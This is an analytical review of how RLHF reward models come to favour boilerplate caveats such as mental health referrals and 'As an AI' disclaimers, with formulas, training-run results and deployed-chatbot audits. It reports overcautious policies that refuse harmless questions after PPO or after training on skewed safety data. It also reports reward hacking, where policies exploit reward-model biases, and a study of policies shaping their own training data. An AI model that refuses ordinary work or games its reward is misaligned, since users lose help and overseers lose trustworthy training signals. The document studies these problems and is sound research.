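Wang and colleagues report both inputs to the formula. Averaged over their three rewriting models, the mental health referral raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 2.82 points and the opening "As an AI" disclaimer raised it by 1.27. The starting rates come from the original answers of their six chat models, where the referral appeared in 6.0% of answers to conspiracy prompts and the disclaimer in 0.4% of answers to political ones.

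For the referral at $b = 1$, the starting odds are $0.06/0.94$, or about 0.064. Multiplying by $e^{2.82}$, which is 16.8, gives odds of 1.07 and a frequency of 52%. The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The third row is the line praising the user's vigilance, which is not a caveat but shows the effect on a habit that is already common at the start. The last two rows are hypothetical and swap the starting rates of the referral and the disclaimer.

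| Added text | Starting rate | Bonus (points) | Rate at b = 1 | Rate at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health referral | 6% | 2.82 | 52% | 95% |
| "As an AI" opening | 0.4% | 1.27 | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Praise for vigilance | 33% | 0.56 | 46% | 60% |
| Referral, if it had started as rare as the disclaimer | 0.4% | 2.82 | 6.3% | 53% |
| Disclaimer, if it had started as common as the referral | 6% | 1.27 | 19% | 45% |

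The starting rate matters about as much as the bonus. The praise for vigilance gets a fifth of the referral's bonus but ends up nearly as common at $b = 1$, because a third of the answers already contained it at the start. On the formula's logarithmic scale, starting at 0.4% instead of 6% is a disadvantage of 2.8 points at $b = 1$, as large as the referral's bonus. At $b = 0.5$ the disadvantage shrinks to 1.4 points, close to the 1.55-point difference between the two bonuses.

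Wang and colleagues also argue that a policy may never learn some of the biases they report, because the text involved is so far from what the starting model writes. The extreme case is triple spaces between words, which appeared in none of the sampled answers. Training would therefore have almost no examples to reinforce, however high the reward.

With a weak penalty of $b = 0.1$, the formula puts both the referral and the disclaimer above 99%, and real training runs often use values that low or lower. Zhang and colleagues started one of their methods at 0.01. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried eight values between 0.0001 and 1.0 and kept whichever worked best. These settings aren't directly comparable with the table because reward models use different scales. For example, dividing both the scores and $b$ by ten leaves the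 best policy unchanged.

Even under a weak penalty, a rare habit is still less likely to take hold, because training stops long before the policy reaches the optimum. A policy can learn only from text that it writes. In a batch of 1,024 responses, the size Zhang and colleagues used, about 61 would contain the referral and 4 the disclaimer, even if every prompt were of the right kind. In a simplified policy whose only adjustable setting is the log-odds of adding the caveat, the first training step is proportional to $p(1-p)d$, which is about 31 times larger for the referral than for the disclaimer.

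### What the calculation assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the bonus is the same for every answer. Some of the referrals in the Skywork audit were added to one-line refusals, where almost any relevant sentence might raise the score. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the starting answers are refusals, that a full answer scores 3 points more than a refusal, and that the referral adds 2.82 points to a refusal but only 0.5 to a full answer. With $b = 1$ and a starting referral rate of 6% in both groups, the best policy writes the referral in 13% of its answers, not 52%. Refusals fall from 50% of answers to about 9%, which leaves far fewer chances to earn the large bonus.

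The starting rates are also uncertain. They come from six chat models, the smallest with a billion parameters, and a policy built on a different model could start much higher or lower. A rate of 0.4% is one answer in 250, so a few more disclaimers in the sample would have made it several times higher.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit rewarded on conspiracy prompts could spread to questions about history or cooking, where the reward model might give it no bonus. Training on those other prompts could also weaken the habit. The formula can't predict which effect would be stronger.

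It also assumes that the anchor stays fixed. Some developers train in rounds and replace the frozen copy with the latest policy after each one, so the odds can grow by a factor of $e^{d/b}$ every round. At $b = 1$, if each round reached its optimum, the disclaimer's modest bonus would raise its rate from 0.4% to 1.4% in the first round, then to 4.8%, 15%, 39% and 70% over the next four.

### Choosing the best of several answers

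A reward model can favour caveats without any change to the policy's parameters. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, either to show the user or to use as training data. A caveat can only win if at least one of the $n$ answers contains it. If each answer contains it with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of that is

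$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.06$ and $n = 16$, the chance that at least one sampled answer contains the referral is 63%, so the selected answer can't contain it more often than that, however large the bonus. For the disclaimer, the limit is 6%.

The actual rate depends on how much the 16 answers differ in other ways. With no bonus, the winner contains the referral 6% of the time. If the answers' scores without the bonus follow a bell curve, the winner contains the referral about 22% of the time when the standard deviation equals the bonus, and about 43% when it is half the bonus. The selection effect is therefore largest when the policy's answers are nearly equal in quality, because a small fixed bonus then often determines which one wins.

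Training the policy on the winning answers raises the starting rate for the next round. If 22% of the answers now contain the referral, 98% of the next sets of 16 will include at least one that does, so selection will rarely be limited by a lack of such answers.

### What training runs have shown

*Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) is an early report of boilerplate in a model trained on a learned score. A language model applying a list of written principles, instead of a human labeller, judged which answers were less harmful. When training went on too long, the model being trained could become harsh with users or add stock reassurance to most of its replies to prompts designed to provoke harm. The reassurance fits the idea of a sentence that raises the score in any reply, but it is not one of the five kinds of caveat, and the paper gives no frequency for it.

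Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the best-documented examples of excessive caution in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common algorithm for the training loop described earlier. In one example, the user asked how serial killers in the 1970s and 1980s escaped justice for so long. The starting model gave a short but reasonable answer about weak evidence and an ineffective justice system.

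After PPO with no drift penalty, the policy refused and repeatedly urged the user to seek help for any mental health concerns. It also mentioned crisis hotlines and told the user to delete violent content. A version trained with a length penalty was much briefer but also refused, so in this case the excess caution wasn't simply a by-product of longer answers. The version trained with a drift penalty answered the question, but added a line, absent from the starting model's answer, telling victims of crime to seek support from the police or other professional services.

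That added line is the closest thing in these papers to a caveat attached to a complete answer. But nobody marked it as a problem, and it comes from a single sampled answer, so it could easily be chance.

A comparison of the same models suggests that PPO without a drift penalty left the model no better than it started, and possibly worse. GPT-4 compared answers from several versions of Llama 3 8B with those of a policy that Miao and colleagues had trained by a new method. On prompts from the harmlessness data, the new policy won 78% of comparisons against the PPO policy trained without the penalty and 69% against the starting model. Against the version trained with a drift penalty, the new policy won 46% of comparisons and tied 33%.

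The other 2025 paper, on information-theoretic reward modelling, adds little independent evidence about caution because it has the same lead author and some of the same sample answers. One of these answers refuses a request involving self-harm or harm to others, then gives general advice on exercise, sleep and diet. Both papers label it overly cautious. The paper's definition of overcaution is more useful. GPT-4 judged whether each answer showed reward hacking, and was told to label an answer overcautious if the answer refused to directly address an ordinary question that had little to do with security. A complete answer with a needless referral at the end wouldn't meet that definition, so even a precise count of hacked answers would leave out the habit that this calculation predicts.

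Zhang and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of the whole process from preference data to policy, but they studied formatting instead of caveats. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, after filtering out every response with bold text or a list. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted response labelled as better. They trained reward models on the resulting data and tested each one on 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting.

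| Biased pairs added | Win rate of the version with a list | Win rate of the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88% |

About 100 pairs were enough to make the reward model favour lists in most comparisons. The win rates don't measure how many points a list earned, but they make a similar bias towards caveats plausible. A single batch of medical questions could produce a few hundred pairs in which labellers chose the version with a referral.

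The researchers then trained policies against these reward models. In the offline setup, a starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The starting model already used bold text and lists heavily. Training increased both, even when the reward model was trained on preference data filtered to remove these features, with no biased pairs added.

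They next compared offline training with training in rounds, using a starting model with milder formatting habits. In each round, they trained the model on 20,000 prompts, used the new version to write the answers for the next round, and updated the anchor. After one round, the policy used the favoured formatting about as much as an offline policy trained on 60,000 prompts. Formatting increased further in later rounds, which matches the prediction that a moving anchor lets the odds grow with each round. PPO also produced more formatting than the offline method, and best-of-n selection exploited the same biases.

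The widely quoted figure of "less than 1%" is the share of biased data that was enough to change the reward model. But the main comparison of training methods used a reward model trained with about 2% biased data (0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs), although some of the runs in rounds used less.

Chat models already use lists and bold text in a large share of their answers, so a policy starts with plenty of examples to reinforce. Referrals on health questions would probably start from a high rate too, but AI disclaimers on political questions would not. The format study is good evidence that a bias can pass from a few labels through a reward model to a policy, but weaker evidence of how quickly that would happen for any given caveat.

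None of these runs isolates caveats. The Anthropic observation concerns stock reassurance, the two papers by Miao and colleagues show general overcaution and refusals, and Zhang and colleagues studied formatting. A suitable experiment would take little extra work, since Lamparth and colleagues have already trained a small chat model against Skywork-V2-8B. Counting referrals and disclaimers in such a model's answers before and after training would directly test the table above.

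### Caveats in deployed models

Most of the data on deployed chatbots concerns health questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* found that medical disclaimers had fallen to about 1% of outputs by 2025. That analysis counts statements such as "I am an AI" but not referrals, so its result is compatible with other studies that find advice to see a professional in nearly every answer.

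*Curbside Chatbots* measures referrals and disclaimers separately. It uses 19 short descriptions of people with mental health problems, each in three versions, as if a clinician, a relative or the person concerned were asking. Each version comes with five questions about treatment. The study sent every combination three times to 41 models, which produced 35,055 answers. A language model then checked each answer for both.

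It found a referral to a professional in 85% of the answers and a disclaimer in 11%. Referrals appeared in 95% of the answers to relatives and patients but in 66% of those to clinicians, and all 41 models gave clinicians fewer referrals. The gap varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a referral in 18% of its answers to clinicians and 86% of its answers to patients, while Grok 4.3 gave one in at least 95% of its answers to every group. Disclaimers were also more common in answers to relatives and patients (14%) than in answers to clinicians (6%), and they appeared most often when the question was about medication.

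The 85% figure may be somewhat high. On a validation sample of 200 answers, the language model found referrals in 85% and human coders in 74%. The coders agreed only weakly with one another about what counted as recommending a professional. They agreed much more about disclaimers, so the comparison of models on disclaimers is more reliable.

In that comparison, 21 of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. The table shows an earlier and a later model from each of six developers, using only the answers to patients.

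| Developer | Earlier model: disclaimer / referral | Later model: disclaimer / referral |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus: 91% / 99% | Qwen 3.8 Max: 4% / 100% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 56% / 98% | Grok 4.6: 40% / 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 31% / 98% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 1% / 93% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 27% / 99% | Kimi K3: 1% / 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 12% / 94% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% / 100% |
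| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2% / 95% | Claude Fable 5: 2% / 99% |

In five of the six pairs, disclaimers became less common while referrals hardly changed. Across the full set of models, the audit found no clear pattern by family or generation. Alibaba's older Qwen3-8B gave patients a disclaimer in 8% of answers, compared with 91% for its successor. The pairs illustrate how quickly one developer's models can change, but they are too few to establish a trend across the industry.

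*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, by Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, tested whether models' caveats vary with the urgency of the case. A doctor and a psychologist rated the urgency of 227 questions that patients had sent to online medical services. In July 2025 the researchers gave every question to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o then graded the 908 answers on a five-step scale: no caveat, general disclaimer, conditional referral, explicit referral and urgent referral. It graded each answer by its strongest caveat, so the study gives no separate rate for disclaimers.

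About 97% of the answers advised seeing a professional, although the raters had judged that online advice was initially enough for a third of the questions. A patient could therefore learn very little from seeing a referral. Even if every answer without one had gone to a low-urgency question, 90% of the answers to low-urgency questions would have included a referral, as would all of the other answers. Seeing one should then raise the odds that the problem needed attention by a factor of 1.1 at most.

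The strength of a referral was a much better guide to urgency than its presence. Across the four models, urgent referrals appeared in 15 of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions (5%) and in 198 of the 600 answers to the rest (33%). Being told to "go to the emergency department" should therefore increase a patient's estimated odds of having a more serious problem almost sevenfold. The models had learned to fit the wording of a referral to the case, but they added some form of referral almost regardless of urgency.

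Longer answers do not explain the referrals, since length and the strength of the caveat were almost uncorrelated across all the answers. Grok 3 averaged 785 words and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 215, yet 89% of each model's answers contained an explicit or urgent referral. GPT-4o graded its own answers along with the others, and its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial, so small differences between the models should carry little weight.

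### Why these rates can't identify the cause

The deployed pattern resembles the calculation, with common referrals and rare disclaimers, but it would look much the same if reward models had nothing to do with it. In the formula, the final rate depends on both the starting rate and the ratio of bonus to penalty, $d/b$, so the bonus can't be inferred from the final rate alone. A policy that ends up with a referral in 95% of its answers could have started at 6% with a ratio of 5.7, at 90% with a ratio of 0.75, or at 95% with no bonus at all.

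A high starting rate of disclaimers is quite plausible for health questions. People who answer medical questions online often tell the asker to see a doctor, and language models learn from that text before chat training. The example answers used in early chat training may raise the rate further, and they could also explain why one Qwen model disclaims constantly and a later one almost never does.

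Developers also make direct decisions about caveats. They can add a second reward signal that discourages "I am an AI". They may see less need for disclaimers as models get better at medicine, or they may want referrals for legal reasons. Instructions from a company that deploys the model are less likely to explain the results of these two audits, because *Curbside Chatbots* used no system prompt and Reis and colleagues used only a generic one.

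Reward models could still have contributed to the decline in disclaimers. The people who rate chat answers give lower marks to AI disclaimers, and a reward model that learned this preference would train a chatbot to leave them out. This would differ from the bonus that Skywork-V2-8B gives one particular disclaimer on political questions. The companies behind most of the audited chatbots don't publish their reward models, so outsiders can't measure how those models score caveats.

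A developer who has the reward model and the saved versions of the policy could determine whether the reward model caused its own chatbot to add more caveats. If so, the change in a caveat's log-odds over training, multiplied by $b$, should equal the reward model's caveat effect on counterfactual pairs. For example, if referrals rose from 6% to 20% at $b = 1$, the implied bonus would be 1.4 points. A measured effect near 1.4 would suggest that the reward model caused the rise. If the measured effect were close to zero, something else must have caused it, such as a habit spreading from other prompts or a second reward signal.

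## Why does the reward persist when caveats carry no information?

A reward model can keep scoring caveats higher long after they stop being informative. It learns to do this from responses in which caveats are a sign of care, and later comparisons may contain almost nothing that would correct it. Researchers have measured parts of this process with other features, such as a keyword, but nobody appears to have tested it with caveats.

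### Referrals on wrong answers

Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) recorded an early example of an empty caveat in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*. In October 2023 they asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot about health claims that fact-checkers had already judged, such as the false claim that vegetarians are unaffected by COVID. The models agreed with 23% to 32% of the false claims even when the question was neutral. The researchers read 100 of these mistaken answers from each model and found a generic line telling the user to consult medical professionals in 25% of ChatGPT's, 28% of GPT-4's and 32% of Bing Copilot's. InstructGPT rarely added one.

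Those models are long obsolete, and more recent chatbots refer users to a professional far more often. The line might have led a user who followed its advice to the truth, but it gave no hint that this particular answer was wrong. Kaur and colleagues don't report how often the line appeared in answers that correctly rejected a false claim, so we can't tell from their figures whether it was a sign of accuracy, error or neither.

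### How a caveat gets its bonus

This derivation uses made-up figures. Suppose that half of the responses in a preference dataset are careful, with sound facts and attention to the risks, and half are careless. Careful responses contain a caveat 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. Seeing a caveat then multiplies the odds that the response is careful by 80/20, or 4. On the logarithmic scale that reward models use, a caveat adds $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

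Training gives the reward model the same number. Consider the pairs where only one response has a caveat. Suppose raters choose the careful response when only one of the two is careful and pick at random otherwise, and suppose the reward model can detect care only through the caveat.

| Response with the caveat | Response without it | Share of these pairs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careless | 64% | The one with the caveat |
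| Careful | Careful | 16% | Either, equally often |
| Careless | Careless | 16% | Either, equally often |
| Careless | Careful | 4% | The one without |

The response with the caveat wins 64% of these pairs outright and half of the 32% that are toss-ups, for a total of 80%. The score gap that best fits the labels is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, even though no rater gave credit for the caveat itself.

The result depends on the mixture of pairs. If every pair had exactly one careful response, the version with the caveat would win 16 times out of 17, and the gap would be 2.77. Because the inputs here are invented, the closeness of that gap to the referral's average bonus in the Skywork audit means nothing. At the other extreme, a reward model that detected care perfectly would gain nothing by rewarding the caveat, because a caveat wins only half the time between equally careful responses. Real reward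 models are probably somewhere in between, since they detect some errors and miss others.

The same arithmetic can produce a penalty. If an admission of doubt appears in 5% of good answers and 15% of poor ones, seeing one changes the log-odds that the answer is good by $\ln(5/15)$, or −1.1. This may partly explain why reward models score hedges lower.

When a chatbot trains on these scores with a drift penalty of $b = 1$, the bonus of 1.39 multiplies the caveat's odds by four, or by much more if the penalty is weaker. If the chatbot ends up adding the caveat to every answer, careful or careless, the evidence from seeing one is $\ln(100/100)$, which is 0. Most of the evidence disappears well before that point. If 98% of careful answers and 90% of careless ones contain the caveat, seeing one provides only 0.09. But the reward model's parameters don't change while the chatbot trains, so it still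 scores any answer 1.39 points higher with the caveat than without.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured a similar failure in simulated robots. They fitted reward models to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model and trained robot policies on the scores. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon. When the reward model had no information about the food, it put too much weight on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the missing information was restored. The distance is like the caveat because it accompanies good feeding in the data, but a policy can bring the spoon close without feeding anyone.

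Accuracy on unseen comparisons doesn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, Tien and colleagues found that learned rewards correctly predicted 93% to 98% of unseen preferences on three tasks. But policies trained on those rewards succeeded in 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same general pattern in language models. Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but people's preference for the answers rises at first and then often falls.

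### Why new comparisons may not correct it

Developers can collect new preference pairs from the updated policy and train the reward model again, which should in principle remove an outdated bonus. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why it may not. Write the score of a response as

$$r = s + w k$$

where $k$ is 1 if the response has a caveat and 0 if not, $w$ is the caveat's weight, and $s$ is the score for everything else. Training changes $w$ in proportion to the gradient of the penalty $-\log P$, which is

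$$\frac{\partial(-\log P)}{\partial w} = -(1 - P)\,(k_{\text{chosen}} - k_{\text{rejected}})$$

If both responses contain the caveat, the last bracket is zero, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is also zero. Training on the pair can change how the reward model scores drug doses or tone, but $w$ stays at 1.39 whichever response the rater chose.

Lamparth and colleagues note that a shift in reward can't be identified from comparisons if it is the same for every response to a prompt. When every response has a caveat, the caveat's bonus is such a shift, so caveat weights of 1.39, 0 and −5 fit the labels equally well.

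This matters even if the policy doesn't add a caveat to every answer. In one audit, recent chatbots referred patients and relatives to a professional 95% of the time. If the policy adds caveats at that rate, only $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$, or 9.5%, of randomly drawn pairs differ on the caveat. Those pairs could also be misleading, because a length limit may have cut off the answer that lacks the usual referral. Raters would then reject it for being incomplete, which would push $w$ up.

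The gradient is exactly zero only in this simple formula. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many features, so pairs that have nothing to do with caveats could raise or lower the bonus.

Pairs of responses with equal content, only one of which has a caveat, would correct the weight. Suppose raters are indifferent to the caveat, so their labels split evenly. At $w = 1.39$ the reward model predicts that the version with the caveat will win 80% of the time. Each label for the version without it then pulls the weight down with strength 0.8, and each label for the version with it pulls the weight up with strength 0.2. The average pull is downward, at 0.3, and it stops only when $w$ reaches 0.

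There is some evidence that such pairs work for other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tuned reward models on counterfactual pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together. The models' skew towards vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%, and their average score on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

Ordinary data collection produces few pairs like this because both responses usually come from the same policy or similar ones, so a developer has to make them on purpose.

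### When a flaw travels with quality

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) comes closest to running the whole process. The title refers to a policy's influence on its own training data: the policy writes the responses that raters compare, so its habits shape the data that will train it. This doesn't require intent, although the word "tampering" suggests it.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give two types of answer when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". About half the answers were accurate and safe but repeated the word "AI" in nearly every sentence. The other half were poor and didn't use the word. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the better answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12%. Twenty human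 raters who labelled 1,000 prompts produced similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%. The raters were choosing quality rather than the word "AI". When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time.

The reward model trained on these pairs learned the opposite preference. It scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of matched pairs, by 0.61 points on average. Training the policy against it with PPO raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. In a separate test, when the researchers made answers with and without the keyword about equally good, best-of-n selection did not make the keyword more common. This is strong evidence that the keyword's link with quality caused the increase.

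If the keyword had been the reward model's only clue to quality, the labels would have justified a gap of $\ln(41.21/0.12)$, or about 5.8 points. The measured gap was 0.61, so the reward model must have detected most of the difference in quality directly. The figure of 1.39 in the caveat example could be too high for the same reason. But the poor answers in this experiment were easy to recognise, since many told the user to do something harmful. A reward model would find it harder to detect a slightly wrong drug dose, and might rely more on the caveat.

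Hahm and colleagues tested the keyword "AI", three kinds of propaganda, promotion of three brands, and three goals such as self-preservation. None of these ten features is a caveat. The keyword isn't an AI disclaimer, because the answers simply mention AI repeatedly. The instructions for writing poor answers asked for harmful orders "without warning about the consequences", so warnings may well have correlated with quality, but the researchers didn't measure this. They also created the link between keyword and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Such a link seems more likely for caveats than for a random keyword, because a writer who thinks about risk will tend both to get the facts right and to mention the danger.

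Over five rounds, they repeatedly collected 2,560 new pairs from the best policy so far, added them to the old data and trained a new reward model. Cancelling pairs, which have the keyword in both responses, rose from 3.12% of the data to 64.52%. The published percentages imply that about 95% of the 10,240 added pairs were cancelling pairs, about 5% had the keyword only in the winner, and almost none had it only in the loser, which is the kind of pair that would correct the reward.

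Even so, the keyword spread more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth. The simple formula doesn't predict this, because the keyword still won nearly every pair that differed on it. Perhaps the new reward models learned a weaker bonus because a smaller share of their training pairs favored the keyword. The answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round, so the developer would have had to accept lower quality along with the lower keyword rate.

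A habit can spread even when the reward model gives it no bonus. Hahm and colleagues used Skywork-V2-8B, which had not been trained on their data, to select the best of several answers. On matched pairs, it scored the version with the keyword much lower, averaging 3.18 against 7.70. Yet the selected answers contained the keyword more often as the number of candidates grew, because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained it. Similarly, if a chatbot's careful answers are the ones with referrals, a reward model that slightly penalizes referrals could still make them more common.

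### Three other explanations

The first alternative is that caveats are valuable to some users, so the bonus is deserved. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the judge preferred the version with the mental health referral in about 21% of pairs, so the referral wasn't always useless. But a 21% win rate corresponds to a score gap of −1.3, whereas the bonus is 2.8. This explanation requires either that human raters disagree strongly with the judge, or that the few users who need the referral benefit so much that an average preference is the wrong standard. The PRISM ratings can't settle this, because Chen and colleagues' phrase list doesn't separate well-placed referrals from filler.

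The bonus could also be only for length. This is plausible for referrals added to five-word refusals, but other results from the same audit count against it as a general explanation. On Python questions, adding notes on assumptions and edge cases to the code's documentation raised the score by 0.26 to 0.77 points, which was not statistically significant, while adding "Hope this helps!" raised it by more. On requests for TikTok ideas, replacing short lines with long ones raised the score by 6.37 points with one rewriter but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. Training a policy with a length penalty wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because Lamparth and colleagues found that such a penalty also made the policy more overconfident. A better test is to compare the caveat with a neutral sentence of the same length.

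Finally, raters or developers may want legal cover, in which case the reward is intended. Kaur and colleagues remark that a disclaimer may satisfy a legal requirement, whatever its effect on users. A fixed line could protect a company even if it tells the reader nothing, and labellers following instructions written for that purpose would always choose it. There is little public evidence on this explanation. The Skywork audit found caveats on conspiracy theories, politics and petty wrongdoing, which aren't the topics where a company would most fear a lawsuit, but the lack of a medical result is only weak evidence against the explanation. A developer who only wants legal cover could also get it more easily by printing a notice below the chat window.

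The table lists what each explanation predicts for three tests. "Proxy" is the account derived above, in which the caveat serves as a sign of care.

| Explanation | Neutral sentence of the same length | Raters comparing otherwise identical answers | Reward model retrained on data where caveats are equally common in careful and careless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Smaller bonus than the caveat | No preference | Bonus disappears |
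| Value to some users | Smaller bonus than the caveat | Prefer the caveat where the risk is real | Bonus remains where the risk is real |
| Length | Same bonus as the caveat | No preference, or prefer any longer answer | Bonus remains |
| Legal cover | Smaller bonus than the caveat | Prefer the caveat only when instructions ask for it | Bonus remains if labellers follow the same instructions |

More than one explanation could be true at once. Suppose a referral adds 2.8 points, a neutral sentence adds 0.9, and raters' own preference for the referral justifies another 0.2. The proxy may not account for all of the remaining 1.7 points, because the reward model may have inherited some of the preference from its pretraining. Only the retraining test can separate the two, because retraining should remove a learned proxy but not an inherited preference. That test also takes the most resources of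 the three, since it requires new preference data and a second reward model.

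## How can the bias be reduced without losing warnings that matter?

Developers can retrain the reward model on edited answers, change its internal state, subtract penalties while the policy trains, or add a second score based on explicit rules. Each method has reduced some bias, but researchers have directly tested these methods on only one of the five kinds of caveat, hedges. The other kinds are harder because a method that removes credit for every caveat also removes credit for a warning that could prevent a death.

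### The scores to aim for

Credit for a caveat should depend on the case. Take one risky question and one harmless one.

| Question | Answer with a caveat | Same answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on warfarin asks which headache tablet to take | Higher score (warns against ibuprofen) | Lower score |
| Someone asks how many bones are in the hand | Lower score (adds "Always consult a doctor") | Higher score |

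Only the comparisons within a row matter. Let $k$ be 1 if the answer has a caveat, let $z$ be 1 if the caveat fits a real risk, and let $s$ be the score for everything else:

$$r = s + k\,(w + v z)$$

The reward model should have a negative $w$ and a $v$ large enough to make $w + v$ positive. For example, suppose well-informed raters choose the version with the caveat 85% of the time on the warfarin question and 40% of the time on the bones question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.73 and −0.41, so $w$ should be −0.41 and $v$ should be 1.73 + 0.41 = 2.14.

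Now suppose the actual reward model adds 1.4 points for any caveat, so that $w$ is 1.4 and $v$ is 0. No single correction then works for both questions. Subtracting 1.4 for every caveat leaves the ibuprofen warning with no credit. Subtracting 1.81 gives the right score on the bones question, but the answer with the ibuprofen warning then scores 0.41 points lower than the one without it.

### Retraining on edited answers

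*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes a method that takes few resources to retrain reward models to favor a chosen feature less. The researchers used four models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset.

1. Label the responses in the original preference pairs for the feature, and keep the pairs in which neither response has it.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature.
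3. Pair the rewritten response with the original preferred one, and label the original as better.
4. For some features, mix in a few hundred ordinary comparisons so that the new data doesn't look too different from normal chat.
5. Train the reward model further on the result.

They tested the models on 100 new matched pairs per feature, made by rewriting twice, as in RATE. The table shows how often the reward model scored the version with more of the feature higher, and how often its ranking differed from the majority of three human raters. Changes are in percentage points.

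| Feature | Edited pairs | Change in how often the model favoured it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Lists | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Flattery | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For length, only the drop in how often the model favoured longer answers is clearly larger than chance, and for lists and flattery neither change is. Vagueness is the closest of the five to a boilerplate caveat, because a vague answer also adds words without committing to much. But the vague answers were about research on language processing, and the researchers rated that feature themselves, so the result may not carry over to "see your doctor" on a health question.

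The method has a flaw that matters more for caveats than for vagueness. Every edited pair has the feature in the rejected response, so these pairs can only lower the feature's weight. Suppose the preferred response is 2 points better on everything else. The downward push on a caveat's weight is then 0.35 when the weight is 1.39, 0.12 when it is 0, and still 0.02 when it is −2. Because the push shrinks but never reverses, training can lower the weight well below what raters' preferences justify. Something like this seems to have happened with lists and flattery. Before retraining, the reward models already favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. Lowering both further probably explains why the models then disagreed with people slightly more.

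To reduce the bias toward caveats, a developer would need two kinds of preference pairs. For harmless questions, the answer without the caveat should be preferred. For risky questions, an answer with a fitting warning should be preferred over both the same answer with no warning and the same answer with a misplaced one. The main expense is having someone sort the questions by risk.

The balance of preferred and rejected refusals in the training data matters too. At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues found that their first reward model trained on human safety comparisons produced a policy that refused every harmless request in their evaluation. Safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, but in them a refusal was the right answer three times as often as the wrong one. Annotators were told to collect varied responses, but not how many harmless requests should include a bad refusal.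 The researchers fixed the data by adding a refusal, drawn from a list of about 50, as a poor response to each harmless request. Safety data in which responses with caveats are usually preferred could cause the same problem.

### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

*DynaCF* uses edited answers as probes instead of training examples. Before training, simple rules produce plainer versions of each preferred response, with less formatting, fewer repeated phrases or a more neutral tone. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the plain versions against the rejected response. If the winning margin changes a lot, the model is probably relying on presentation, and that pair gets less weight:

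$$\text{weight} = \max(0.1,\; 1 - \text{sensitivity})$$

Sensitivity is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty when an edit makes the rejected response score higher than the chosen one. If the edits shift the margin by 0.4 points on average and never reverse which response scores higher, the pair keeps 60% of its weight.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, with and without the method. With it, accuracy on the hard questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark that compares correct but plain answers with polished wrong ones, rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The method increased computation by 12% to 13%. The smaller model did slightly worse when the researchers also trained it on the edited pairs, with the plain version labelled as the winner, than when they used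 the pairs only as probes.

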